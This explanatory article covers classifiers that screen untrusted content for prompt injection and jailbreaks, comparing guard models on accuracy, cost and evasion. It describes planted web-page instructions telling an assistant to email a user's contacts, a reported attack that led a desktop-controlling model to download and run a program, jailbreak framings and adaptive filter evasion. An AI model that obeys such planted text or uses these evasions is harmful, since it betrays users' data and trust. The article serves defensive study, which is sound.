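# Screening untrusted content with smaller models: how such classifiers are evaded, and when to use the main model instead

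## What a content classifier does and what it is up against

A content classifier reads text or an image and returns a verdict or score on whether the content is harmful or an attack. Developers put classifiers around the main model, the large language model that does the user's task, because it takes in a lot of untrusted content, meaning material that nobody has checked. This includes web pages, emails, output from software tools and prompts from unknown users. Some people write such content to make the model misbehave.

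The classifier is often a guard model, which is separate from the main model and usually much smaller. The alternative is self-guarding, in which the main model, or another copy of it, classifies the content before the main model works on it.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page about a walking route. The assistant can also look up the user's contacts and send email. Whoever wrote the page has planted a few sentences between two paragraphs, telling AI assistants to send the user's contacts to an outside address. The assistant should summarise the route without sending the email. A classifier can help either by keeping the planted sentences away from the main model or by stopping the model from acting on them.

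### Two threats

The user in this example is the victim. The attack is a prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to redirect the model from the user's task by planting instructions in content it reads. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes a prompt to get the model to produce something it is meant to refuse, such as instructions for building a weapon. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections*, a guide for developers who build on Claude models, organizes its advice by this distinction.

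The distinction between prompt injection and jailbreaking is more settled than the use of the terms. Willison (2024), who coined "prompt injection" by analogy with an older attack on databases, complained that people kept using it to mean jailbreaking. In his definitions, which *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection attacks an application by joining untrusted text to the developer's trusted prompt, while jailbreaking attacks the safety filters inside the model itself. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out that two standard references, OWASP's 2025 list of risks for language model applications and MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks, instead classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Some vendors promise "prompt injection protection" without saying which attacks they mean, so buyers have to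 ask which ones are covered.

Later in 2024, Willison reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had demonstrated a real attack like the web-page example, against an early version of Claude that could operate a desktop computer. The page contained a plain request to download a program and run it, and the model did so.

### Where a classifier can sit

A developer can place a classifier at four points between the user's request and its consequences, and the planted sentences look different from each.

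A classifier that screens the user prompt reads only a harmless request to summarise a page about a walk. The page has not arrived yet, so the classifier cannot catch the injection, however good it is. It can catch a jailbreak in the prompt before the main model uses any computation on it.

The next point to screen is the tool result, which here is the text of the fetched page. A classifier at this point reads the planted sentences before the main model does. Anthropic's guide recommends passing the tool's raw output to a small model and handing the content on only if that model reports no injection. However, web pages are full of legitimate instructions, such as recipes and installation guides, and a classifier that reads only the page doesn't have the user's request to judge them against. It also can't determine whether the main model would have obeyed planted instructions. Anthropic's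 suggested wording for the check deliberately leaves that question out and covers only whether such instructions are present.

A classifier on the model's output reads the summary. It would detect private user data or toxic content there, and it catches cases that no check on the prompt could. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, an undated comparison by Artificial Analysis in partnership with NVIDIA, gives the example of an image generator that receives a benign prompt and still produces an inappropriate picture. But if the main model has sent the contacts by email and then written a faithful summary of the walk, the summary contains no sign of the email.

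The last point to screen is the proposed action. Before the system sends the email, a classifier compares the message and its recipient with the user's request, and a request for a summary gives no reason to email anyone. The classifier only has to notice that the action does not fit the task, so it can catch an attack it does not recognise. It will miss harm that involves no action, such as planted text that makes the summary recommend a fraudulent shop. Anthropic's computer-use tool comes close to this arrangement. Its classifiers look for injections in screenshots and steer the model to ask the user for confirmation before it acts, but they check the incoming content rather than the action. Not every guard model can check actions. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, notes that Meta's Llama Guard and Prompt Guard 2 cannot represent tool schemas, the formal descriptions of what a tool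 does and what values it accepts.

A check at each position also adds time and expense to every request. Artificial Analysis observes that a check on the input can often run before or alongside the main model, while a check on the output may delay text that is ready for the user.

### Counting the errors

Most classifiers produce a score, say between 0 and 1, and the developer chooses a threshold. Content that scores at or above the threshold is flagged, and the rest passes. An evasion occurs when an attack or a harmful item passes as safe.

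Suppose the assistant fetches 100 web pages, 20 of which contain planted instructions, and the main model obeys half of the planted instructions that reach it. The figures below, invented for illustration, show the same classifier at two thresholds.

| | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack pages flagged | 16 | 10 |
| Attack pages passed (evasions) | 4 | 10 |
| Harmless pages flagged | 8 | 2 |
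| Harmless pages passed | 72 | 78 |
| False negative rate | 4 of 20 = 20% | 10 of 20 = 50% |
| False positive rate | 8 of 80 = 10% | 2 of 80 = 2.5% |
| Attacks the main model obeys | 2 | 5 |
| Attack success rate | 2 of 20 = 10% | 5 of 20 = 25% |

The false negative rate is the share of harmful items that the classifier lets through, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Each rate is calculated within one of those groups, so neither depends on how common attacks are. The number of false alarms per correct alarm does depend on that, and in real traffic usually far fewer than one page in five contains an attack. Product pages often report recall, which is one minus the false negative rate, and specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate.

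With the threshold at 0.7 instead of 0.3, the classifier flags six fewer harmless pages but misses six more attacks. Changing the threshold can't reduce both kinds of error at once; that requires a better classifier. A false negative rate therefore means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve their aim against the whole system. Here it would be 50% with no classifier. A developer can lower it with a better classifier or with a main model that ignores more attacks.

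### Why one classifier rarely serves both threats

A jailbreak is usually recognizable from its text, because it asks for something forbidden or pressures the model to drop its rules. An injection can be worded like an ordinary request. For example, "Forward the latest invoice to this address" is legitimate when the user types it but an attack when a web page contains it. The difference depends on where the text came from and what the user wanted, so a classifier trained to detect harmful content finds nothing harmful in it.

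The measurements fit this account. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, a single-author preprint, tested three small detectors: one from the company ProtectAI and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2, with 86 million and 22 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Biswas set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of a set of harmless standalone prompts, then used the same threshold in every test. On jailbreak prompts, ProtectAI's detector missed 14%, the larger Prompt Guard 1% and the smaller one 8%. On 150 documents with a planted instruction that changed the model's task but said nothing harmful, they missed 69%, 69% and 97%, respectively. On 60 documents with planted scams and misinformation, the larger Prompt Guard missed only 22%, compared with 65% for ProtectAI's detector and 90% for the smaller Prompt Guard. The larger Prompt Guard, at least, seems to have reacted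 more to the harmful wording than to the misplaced instruction.

Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, tested his own detector against existing ones and found that two guard models from the same vendor had quite different strengths.

| Share flagged | Llama Guard | Prompt Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 97.4% | 36.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 28.9% | 48.5% |
| Injections in outside content | 27.4% | 37.3% |
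| Harmless items | 3.0% | 0.4% |

Llama Guard catches nearly every openly stated harmful request but fewer than a third of the jailbreaks, so even when the user is the adversary, screening involves two rather different tasks. Both models miss most injection attacks.

Prompt Guard 2 misses 1% of jailbreaks in Biswas's study and more than half in Fomin's. Both figures are correct, but neither is a general miss rate for the model, because the studies used different test prompts and thresholds. Biswas set a very low threshold of 0.004 for the 86-million-parameter version, which also flagged 17% of the harmless prompts in his jailbreak set. In Fomin's test, Prompt Guard 2 flagged 0.4% of harmless items.

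A single model may still be able to do both jobs. *JavelinGuard* (2025) says that existing guard models can't detect jailbreaks and injections without also counting merely harmful content as a jailbreak, and argues for lightweight models that can. Anthropic's guide instead uses one small general-purpose model at two positions with a different question at each, which a guard model with one fixed verdict does not allow. The model checks whether the user's prompt refers to harmful, illegal or explicit activities, and whether the tool result contains an attempt to redirect the assistant.

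### From spam filters to guard models

Spammers were evading classifiers long before language models. Early statistical spam filters gave each word a weight based on how much more often it occurred in spam than in legitimate mail, then added up the weights. They worked well until spammers began to disguise telltale words and pad their messages with innocent ones. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) knew of no systematic approach to the problem, and in *Adversarial Classification* they proposed treating it as a game between two players. One player builds the classifier. The other can alter malicious items, at a cost for each change, and gains something whenever an altered item passes. A rational adversary finds the lowest-cost alteration that gets past the classifier and makes it only if the gain exceeds the cost. In this model, a filter can be worth having even if someone could evade it,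 provided that evasion costs more than it brings in. The model also explains why retraining on fresh data is not a complete answer, because adversaries change the data in response to the classifier.

Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the adversary knew the classifier perfectly. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called that unrealistic and asked how much an attacker could learn by sending test items and seeing which ones passed. They proved that for linear classifiers, which included those spam filters, a manageable number of queries was enough to find a nearly optimal evasion, under certain assumptions about how the attacker weighs changes to an item. They argued for publishing such results because defenders cannot fix weaknesses they have not found.

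Lowd and Meek measured this in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, using filters they had trained on 500,000 messages from Hotmail users. With the false positive rate held at 10%, an attacker with no access to the filter could get half of the blocked spam through by adding 150 well-chosen words or fewer. An attacker who could test messages against the filter needed 30. This second attack was adaptive, meaning that it was adjusted to the particular defence, usually over repeated attempts. The gap between 150 and 30 words is an early measure of how much repeated attempts help an attacker. Frequent retraining helped in preliminary tests.

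The next generation of classifiers moderated what people posted online. Perspective, from Google's Jigsaw unit, scored comments for toxicity, insults and threats, and OpenAI and Microsoft offered similar services. When chatbots arrived, these tools were the obvious ones to reuse. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gives four reasons why they fell short. They did not distinguish what a user asks from what an assistant answers. Each enforced a fixed policy. Developers could use them only through a paid or hosted service, so they could not retrain them. They also ran on small, conventional models that were less capable than large language models.

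Meta built its classifier, Llama Guard, from a language model. Llama Guard receives a list of forbidden categories in plain words, a conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's side or the assistant's. It answers "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability it gives to that first word is its score. A developer can change the policy by rewriting the list. On Meta's own test prompts, Llama Guard scored 0.945 on a measure of how well a classifier separates unsafe from safe items across all thresholds (1 is perfect), against 0.764 for OpenAI's moderation service. On OpenAI's test set, the service scored slightly higher, 0.856 to 0.847, so part of Llama Guard's large lead on Meta's prompts probably comes from the test following Meta's policy.

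Inan and colleagues had listed small size as a fault of the older tools, yet they built Llama Guard on the smallest of the three Llama 2 models, with 7 billion parameters, largely to keep running costs down. They also warned that Llama Guard might be open to prompt injection because it is itself a language model. Running costs are still a constraint. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that are themselves Claude models and must process trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) while adding little computation.

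The designer of such a system therefore has to decide whether the component that judges content must be as capable as the component that acts on it. An attacker chooses how to write orders for the assistant, and can look for a form that the main model will understand and the guard will not. The guard's task still looks easier than the main model's, since it only has to detect that a page about a walk contains such orders, and doesn't have to summarise anything or send email.

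## The models that can do the screening, and what they cost

Guard models range from 22 million to more than 100 billion parameters. The available models fall into four types, which differ in how they classify content and in what a developer must do to change the policy they apply.

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 screening systems from 17 developers on accuracy, delay and price. None of the three authors sells a guard model. They ran the smaller open models on a rented H100, a data-centre GPU, and called the rest over the internet, sending one item at a time, so only the times for hosted models include network delay.

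### Encoder classifiers

The smallest guards are encoders, language models that condense a passage into a list of numbers but don't write text. A final layer turns those numbers into a score for each label, and the guard outputs the label with the highest score. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 has two labels, "benign" and "malicious". Biswas tested both of its sizes, 22 million and 86 million parameters, which are built on encoders from Microsoft.

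These models are fast and cheap. hipocap's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*, a re-upload of Meta's documentation, lists a latency of 19 milliseconds for the smaller model and 92 for the larger on an A100, an older data-centre GPU. Waibl and colleagues measured about 30 milliseconds for either model on an H100, at a running cost of three or four cents per million tokens. In Meta's own jailbreak test, the larger model caught 97.5% of attacks and the smaller one 88.7%, both at a 1% false positive rate. The smaller model's performance drops more outside English because its base model had no multilingual training.

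Meta designed Prompt Guard 2 to flag only text that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not the text is harmful. The first version had a separate label for embedded instructions that a model might follow by accident, but Meta dropped that label because it considered it too broad to be useful. The narrower definition probably explains much of what Biswas found, since the model wasn't trained to catch planted instructions that are politely worded and don't override anything. A developer who wants different behaviour can't give Prompt Guard a new written policy, and has to fine-tune it by training it further on labelled examples from the application.

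Prompt Guard 2 reads at most 512 tokens at a time. Meta advises splitting longer inputs into segments and scanning them in parallel, so a 2,000-token web page needs at least four scans. Each additional scan raises the chance of a false alarm on the page. If each of four segments of a harmless page had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the page would have a 3.9% chance of at least one (1 − 0.99⁴). Splitting also hides context from the classifier, so a planted instruction that straddles a boundary may look harmless in both halves unless the developer makes the segments overlap, which requires extra scans.

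### Small generative guards

A generative guard is a language model fine-tuned to write a verdict. Llama Guard was an early example, and most of its successors have between half a billion and 12 billion parameters.

Shieldstral, a guard with 3 billion parameters from the French company Mistral, shows how a written word becomes a score. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, describe an input with three parts: an instruction that sets how strict to be, a yes-or-no question such as "Does this content promote violence?", and the content itself. A language model assigns a number to every token it could write next, and a higher number means a likelier token. Shieldstral's software keeps only the numbers for "yes" and "no", here *z*_yes and *z*_no, and computes

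*s* = exp(*z*_yes) / (exp(*z*_yes) + exp(*z*_no)).

The score depends only on the difference between *z*_yes and *z*_no. If *z*_yes is 2 and *z*_no is 0, the score is 0.88. If they are equal, it is 0.5, which is the threshold Calvi and colleagues use. The model needs to produce only one token, so nearly all the computation goes into reading the content.

The developer changes the policy by rewriting the question. This only works if the model answers the specific question rather than flagging anything unpleasant, so Mistral trained it on pairs in which the same violent text appears with a question about violence, where the right answer is yes, and with a question about a neighbouring category, where it is no. The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* notes that Mistral released the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, so companies can run it on their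 own hardware. At two bytes per parameter, it needs about 6 gigabytes of memory, which many ordinary graphics cards have, while a model with 12 billion parameters would need 24.

Other guards of this type return a label from a fixed set. Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, labels content "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", and the developer decides whether "controversial" counts as harmful. In tests by Waibl and colleagues, the version with 8 billion parameters caught 94.9% of harmful prompts when it did and 82.3% when it did not. NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard, also with 8 billion parameters, returns a rating and a list of which of 23 categories were violated. NVIDIA's newer Nemotron 3.5 guard has 4 billion parameters, also accepts images, and can generate reasoning before its answer. Meta's Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, classifies text and images using a standard list of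 categories.

Published sources disagree about which of these guards accept a custom policy. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of reasoning models, lists PolyGuard as able to take custom categories and Google's ShieldGemma as unable to, while Calvi and colleagues list the reverse. *TRACE* also lists the first Llama Guard's categories as fixed, although Inan and colleagues designed it so that developers could rewrite them. A developer can find out whether a guard accepts a custom policy by giving it a rule that contradicts its defaults and checking whether its verdicts change.

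### Guards that reason over a written policy

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which has 20 billion or 120 billion parameters, takes a policy document as its instructions and writes out its reasoning about the content before giving a verdict. Artificial Analysis published the policy it wrote for this model. The policy distinguishes requests for harmful help from harmless mentions of a sensitive topic, lists nine kinds of forbidden content, and gives six labeled examples. It also tells the model never to follow instructions inside the message it is judging. The model needs this warning because, unlike an encoder, which can only choose a label, it can follow an attacker's instructions as well as the policy's.

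Editing a document is easier than retraining, and a reviewer can read the reasoning when a verdict looks wrong. But reasoning takes time and output tokens. Waibl and colleagues measured 0.51 seconds per item for the smaller version through a hosting service, compared with 0.19 seconds for Qwen3Guard on their own GPU. The reasoning guard also returns a label, while Shieldstral returns a score, so the developer has no threshold to adjust. A reasoning guard doesn't have to be large. IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1 has 8 billion parameters, also takes a written criterion, and can answer with or without reasoning.

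### A small general model with a screening prompt

The fourth option is an ordinary small chat model with a prompt that tells it what to look for. Anthropic suggests Claude Haiku 4.5 for this job. It also recommends structured outputs, a setting that forces the reply into a fixed format, so that the application can branch on the verdict without interpreting free text. Developers can change the screening policy in minutes by editing the prompt. They can't download Claude models, so the content they screen has to go to Anthropic or to a cloud provider that hosts Claude.

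The Singapore government's technology agency, GovTech, built a more elaborate version to protect public-service chatbots. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) describes the steps. The judge, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, first strips away any framing as fiction, research or code to find the underlying request. It assigns that request a draft category, critiques its draft, and then gives a verdict with low, medium or high confidence. The software converts the verdict into a score, from 0 for "safe, high confidence" to 1 for "attack, high confidence". This lets operators set a threshold again, although the score can take only six values. Writing all of this out brings the delay to about 1.5 seconds.

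Longer prompts do not always improve accuracy. Waibl and colleagues tested three prompts on four general models, using 1,400 harmful and harmless requests. GPT-5.2 was 93.9% accurate when simply told to classify each request as harmful or not, but 86.1% and 89.8% accurate with two longer prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 74.5% with the short prompt to 84.5% with either longer one. A prompt that works well on one model may therefore need rewriting for another.

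Waibl and colleagues measured the delays in the table on harmful and harmless prompts, except for Prompt Guard, which they tested on jailbreaks and injections. They did not test Shieldstral.

| | Parameters | Delay per item | To change the policy | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 22 or 86 million | 0.03 s | Fine-tune | Own hardware |
| Shieldstral | 3 billion | – | Rewrite the question | Own hardware |
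| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 or 8 billion | 0.19 s | Fine-tune, or recount "controversial" | Own hardware |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 0.29 s | Fine-tune | Own hardware or hosted |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 0.51 s | Rewrite the policy | Own hardware or hosted |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Not published | 0.68 s | Rewrite the prompt | Hosted only |

### What a million tool results a day costs

Suppose an assistant service fetches a million tool results a day, each 2,000 tokens long. The daily cost of screening is

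results × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price).

The input totals 2 billion tokens a day. The assumed output is 10 tokens per verdict, or 300 for gpt-oss-safeguard, including its reasoning. The prices are the ones Waibl and colleagues listed in June 2026. Newer frontier models have come out since, and the same formula works with their prices.

| Screener | Price per million tokens, input / output | Cost per day |
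|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion | $0.07 / $0.30 | $230 |
| Llama Guard 4 | $0.20 / $0.20 | $402 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.00 / $5.00 | $2,050 |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 / $22.50 | $5,225 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $3.00 / $15.00 | $6,150 |

Over a year, Llama Guard 4 would cost about $147,000 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about $2.2 million. Haiku 4.5 is small by Anthropic's standards but still costs five times as much as Llama Guard 4. Almost all of the bill is for input, because the screener processes far more tokens than it generates. Output becomes a larger share if an expensive model reasons before giving its verdict. At 300 output tokens per verdict, Sonnet would cost $10,500 a day, or about $3.8 million a year. The screening instructions also count as input, so a 500-token policy raises the input cost by a quarter.

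Running a guard on rented hardware can be cheaper still if there is enough traffic to process many items together. Waibl and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard's larger version on an A100 at $1.50 an hour, in batches of 512. Each prompt and its answer took about 27 milliseconds of GPU time. The cost of running GPT-5.2 on the same items implies that they averaged roughly 500 tokens. If the time grows in proportion to length, a 2,000-token tool result takes about 110 milliseconds and a million of them take 30 hours. Two GPUs could do that in a day for $72. This rough estimate assumes steady traffic. A company that rents enough GPUs for its busiest hour also pays for them during quiet hours, and items in a large batch have to wait for one another.

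Batching also determines whether the smallest guards save money. The 0.6-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3Guard both took 0.19 seconds to screen a single prompt. In batches, the smaller version took 2 milliseconds per prompt and the larger one took 10.

### Whether a larger guard is more accurate

Most comparisons of guard models report an F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that really are harmful. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and a perfect classifier scores 100%. The score depends on how common harmful items are in the test. A classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate scores 92% when half the items are harmful but 26% when one in a hundred is. F1 scores can therefore rank guards within one test, but they are a poor guide to how a guard will perform on real traffic.

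A model's size has little to do with its rank on fixed benchmarks. Calvi and colleagues averaged F1 over public tests of harmful prompts and answers. Shieldstral scored 84.9%, the same as gpt-oss-safeguard, which is nearly seven times larger. The Decoder reports 84.0% for Qwen3Guard (8 billion parameters), 83.3% for Nemotron 3.5 (4 billion), and 69.1% for Llama Guard 4 (12 billion). Mistral ran these tests itself, and its model, Shieldstral, was trained on a huge collection of public safety data, so it was probably well prepared for public benchmarks.

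Other comparisons of large and small versions of the same guard show similar results. Waibl and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard caught 92.7% of harmful prompts at 0.6 billion parameters and 94.9% at 8 billion. How the developer counts "controversial" made a much larger difference. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes a family of guards for AI agents. The version with 0.8 billion parameters scored an F1 of 94.9%, and the one with 9 billion scored 97.0%. The best rival scored 84.8% on that benchmark, which the guards' developers had built for the purpose. On a second benchmark drawn from other sources, the family's best score fell to 91.3% while the rival scored 84.7%, so about half of the lead came from the choice of test.

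Size seems to matter more when the policy is unfamiliar. Calvi and colleagues wrote a second set of 52 categories, with names and boundaries different from those in Shieldstral's training data, and generated pairs of texts that fell just inside and just outside each category. gpt-oss-safeguard had the highest F1, at 94.1%, and Shieldstral scored 91.3%. But the larger model also had a written policy for each category and reasoned at length before it answered. Nemotron 3.5, with only 4 billion parameters, reasoned too and scored 91.8%, slightly ahead of Shieldstral, so reasoning may account for some of the larger model's lead. Training clearly made a difference. Before any safety training, Shieldstral's base model never flagged anything. Training on public data brought its F1 on a validation set of unfamiliar policies to 61%, and adding the generated pairs raised it to 84%.

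Waibl and colleagues found that when general models are used as guards, newer or larger ones mostly raise fewer false alarms rather than catch more attacks. On jailbreak tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was a real improvement over its predecessor, since both caught about 77% of the attacks but the newer model flagged 14.4% of the harmless prompts and the older one 25.6%. Mistral's Ministral with 14 billion parameters flagged 9.7% of the harmless prompts, against 29.3% for the version with 3 billion, but it also caught fewer attacks, 68% against 74%. The larger Ministral may just flag fewer prompts of every kind, which a developer could get from a smaller model by raising the threshold.

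### Specialised guards against general models

Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, argued that general models were outperforming specialised guards. The "bitter lesson" is the idea in AI research that general methods that exploit more computation tend to beat methods tailored to one task. The study compared five commercial or open-source guards with six frontier models that were asked whether a prompt was harmful. On a combined measure of detection and false alarms, GPT-4 scored 0.93 and the best guard, NVIDIA's NeMo, scored 0.82. NeMo itself ran on a general model, GPT-3.5, with an elaborate prompt.

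Some of that gap comes from testing tools on tasks they were not built for. Prompt Guard caught none of the plainly worded requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but Meta built it to detect attempts to override instructions, which those requests did not contain. Llama Guard 4, which Meta built to recognise harmful content, is a fairer comparison. It caught 70% of those requests, while GPT-4 caught all of them.

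A year later, *BELLS-O*, by Mariaccia and new co-authors, tested newer guards separately on each task and found more mixed results. The table shows a leading system of each kind.

| Task | Specialised guard: caught / harmless flagged | General model: caught / harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | Qwen3Guard, 8 billion: 94.9% / 0.0% | gpt-oss-120b: 93.5% / 0.3% |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard: 95.3% / 81.9% | GPT-5.2: 90.5% / 15.9% |
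| Prompt injections | PIGuard: 92.1% / 0.3% | gpt-oss-120b: 69.2% / 2.6% |

Specialised guards and general models were equally accurate on openly harmful prompts, and the guards were typically about five times faster. A developer who only needs to moderate content has little reason to pay for a large general model.

For jailbreaks, the general models did better because the specialised detectors flagged so many harmless prompts. This result depends on Waibl and colleagues' decision to label a harmless question inside a jailbreak template as harmless, so a detector that flagged the template was wrong. An operator willing to block everyone who pastes in such a template would count many of those flags as correct.

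The prompt injection result is the weakest of the three, although two specialised detectors, PIGuard and Lakera Guard, appear to win clearly. Waibl and colleagues acknowledge that they asked the general models whether content was harmful, not whether it contained an injection. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught only about a third of the injections when asked that question, but this is little evidence for or against Anthropic's advice to ask Haiku specifically about attempts to redirect the assistant. The attacks came from two public collections, and Le and colleagues regard one of them, published by the company deepset, as too dated and repetitive for testing modern guards.

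Le and colleagues made their own test instead. They took 770 harmless messages from Singapore's public-service chatbots, including brusque commands that resemble attacks, and generated 159 attacks by having GPT-4o refine its attempts against the chatbots. The false positive rates below are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

| | Attacks caught | Harmless flagged | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
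| Prompt Guard | 15.7% | 4.8% | 0.04 s |
| ProtectAI's detector | 39.6% | 17.3% | 0.04 s |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion | 54.1% | 9.6% | 1.00 s |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 73.6% | 1.9% | 0.53 s |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite as judge | 86.8% | 3.9% | 1.52 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) as judge | 91.8% | 4.8% | 2.02 s |

The general models caught the most attacks, using a prompt written for this task. They were Google's small, cheap models, so a good guard does not have to be a frontier model. The comparison may have favoured them, though, because GovTech was evaluating a system it had built and deployed, and it wrote the judge's instructions with attacks like these in mind. Nobody fine-tuned the specialised guards for Singapore's chatbots, although Meta recommends this kind of fine-tuning for Prompt Guard. Amazon's prompt-attack filter, part of Bedrock Guardrails, appears to have flagged 767 of the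 770 harmless messages but only 59 of the 159 attacks. That is close to the reverse of what a filter should do, so it looks like an error, perhaps in the labels or settings.

The comparison by Artificial Analysis is of limited use in this dispute because it scores only whether a user's prompt is harmful and includes no tool results. It covers 7,232 prompts from three public datasets, ranks guards by their average F1, and includes two general gpt-oss models with a short classifier prompt. NVIDIA partnered on the work and its guards are among the models compared, though Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently.

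Most of this evidence comes from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Meta, Mistral, Alibaba, NVIDIA, IBM and Google give away the weights of their guards. OpenAI does the same with gpt-oss-safeguard and also runs a free moderation service. Microsoft and Amazon sell screening as part of their clouds. Anthropic recommends a call to Haiku for every tool result and charges for each call. Lakera sells a specialised guard, and its *Stop letting models grade their own homework* argues against using general models as judges at all. Lakera reasons that every model built on the transformer, the standard design for language models, is vulnerable to prompt injection, so such a judge has the same weakness it is supposed to guard against.

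The argument has some force against any guard that reads instructions, including Llama Guard, Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard, because an attacker can write instructions to the guard as well as to the main model. It does not distinguish specialised guards from general ones. Prompt Guard is also a transformer, and it can fail to recognise a planted instruction even though it cannot obey one. A buyer needs to know how often each guard fails on attacks its developers have not seen.

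## Evidence on how often small guard models are evaded

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten public guard models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters. Nine came from Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI, and the tenth was a community version of Llama Guard. Each model classified 1,445 prompts in 21 categories, some already published and some new. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%. Its accuracy was 91.0% on the published prompts and 33.8% on the new ones.

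### How much of the drop is real

The new set has 145 prompts, of which a guard should flag 135 and pass 10. The published set has 1,300, of which about 500 are harmless conversations. (Young's list of sources adds up to 100 prompts too many, but the counts by category are consistent.) Harmless prompts are a larger share of the published set, so the two scores measure different things. A guard that never flagged anything would score 38% on the published prompts and 7% on the new ones, and that 31-point drop would have nothing to do with new attacks.

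A fairer comparison uses only the harmful prompts in each set. Young does not report it, but the other figures give a fairly close estimate. Qwen3Guard flagged 82.0% of all 935 harmful prompts, or about 767. It classified 49 of the 145 new prompts correctly. Ten of the 145 were harmless, so it caught between 39 and 49 of the 135 harmful ones. It therefore caught at least 718 of the 800 harmful published prompts. The same calculation gives the figures below for the nine guards whose scores Young reports separately for new and published prompts.

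| | Harmless flagged | Harmful published prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 9% | about 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard, 7 billion | 8% | about 84% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, 8 billion | 12% | about 82% | 43–50% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | 36% | about 59% | 47–55% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2, 5 billion | 34% | about 50% | 46–53% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard, 8 billion | 10% | about 49% | 19–26% |
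| ShieldGemma, 2 billion | 6% | about 48% | 22–30% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 4% | about 33% | 24–32% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 3% | about 22% | 19–27% |

The scores of the three strongest guards do drop, by 30 to 60 points. The larger Llama Guard loses almost nothing, because it catches few of the harmful prompts in either set. Most of the published harmful prompts are jailbreaks, which Fomin also found Llama Guard weak on. Young suggests that Granite Guardian 3.2 and the smaller Llama Guard may be better choices against new attacks because their scores drop least. However, both flag about a third of harmless prompts and only about half of harmful ones, so their small drops are weak evidence for choosing them.

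Young wrote the new prompts. Many present a harmful request as academic research or a corporate security exercise, and others use emotional pressure. Annotators agreed closely on the labels, with a kappa of 0.89 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), but that doesn't show that the labels match the policies the guards enforce. One group of ten "boundary" prompts includes a question about which household chemicals people should never mix. Another group includes a prompt in which a customer asks for a late refund after a death in the family. Young's labels mark nearly all the prompts in both groups as ones to refuse, so a guard trained to detect violence, weapons and crime scores a miss when it passes the refund request, which isn't something it was trained to detect.

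The new prompts are also subtler than the published ones. Taken together, the guards wrongly passed the business-themed prompts in 87% of verdicts, compared with 8% to 24% for the plainly worded requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set. The drop therefore reflects novelty, subtlety and debatable labels together. Young acknowledges that the study can't prove the guards had memorised public test prompts, and puts the margin of error on the new set at about eight points. The results are good reason to distrust a high score on published prompts, but they aren't enough to establish a general evasion rate or rank the guards reliably.

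### Unfamiliar datasets and formats

In a more controlled test of the same problem, Fomin trained activation probes, very small classifiers that read a model's internal activations instead of the text, on 18 collections of attacks and harmless prompts. Test prompts usually come from the same collections as the training prompts, but in the stricter test Fomin left one whole collection out of training and tested the probe on it. He measured the results by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

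With Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), the AUC was 0.996 in the usual test and 0.912 in the stricter one. Across four models, the stricter test lowered the AUC by 0.08 to 0.165. Results varied more between individual collections. On one, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1%. A probe on the Llama model detected 98.9% of the injections in a collection of attacks placed in tool results, while a probe on a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters detected none of them.

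Fomin suspects that the probes partly learn to recognise where a prompt came from. Eleven of the collections contain only attacks or only harmless text, so a probe can classify a prompt correctly from cues such as the format of a company email. A simple classifier could identify a prompt's collection from the model's activations 86% to 97% of the time, depending on how Fomin represented the activations. Seven standard techniques for making classifiers less dependent on their data sources failed to close the gap.

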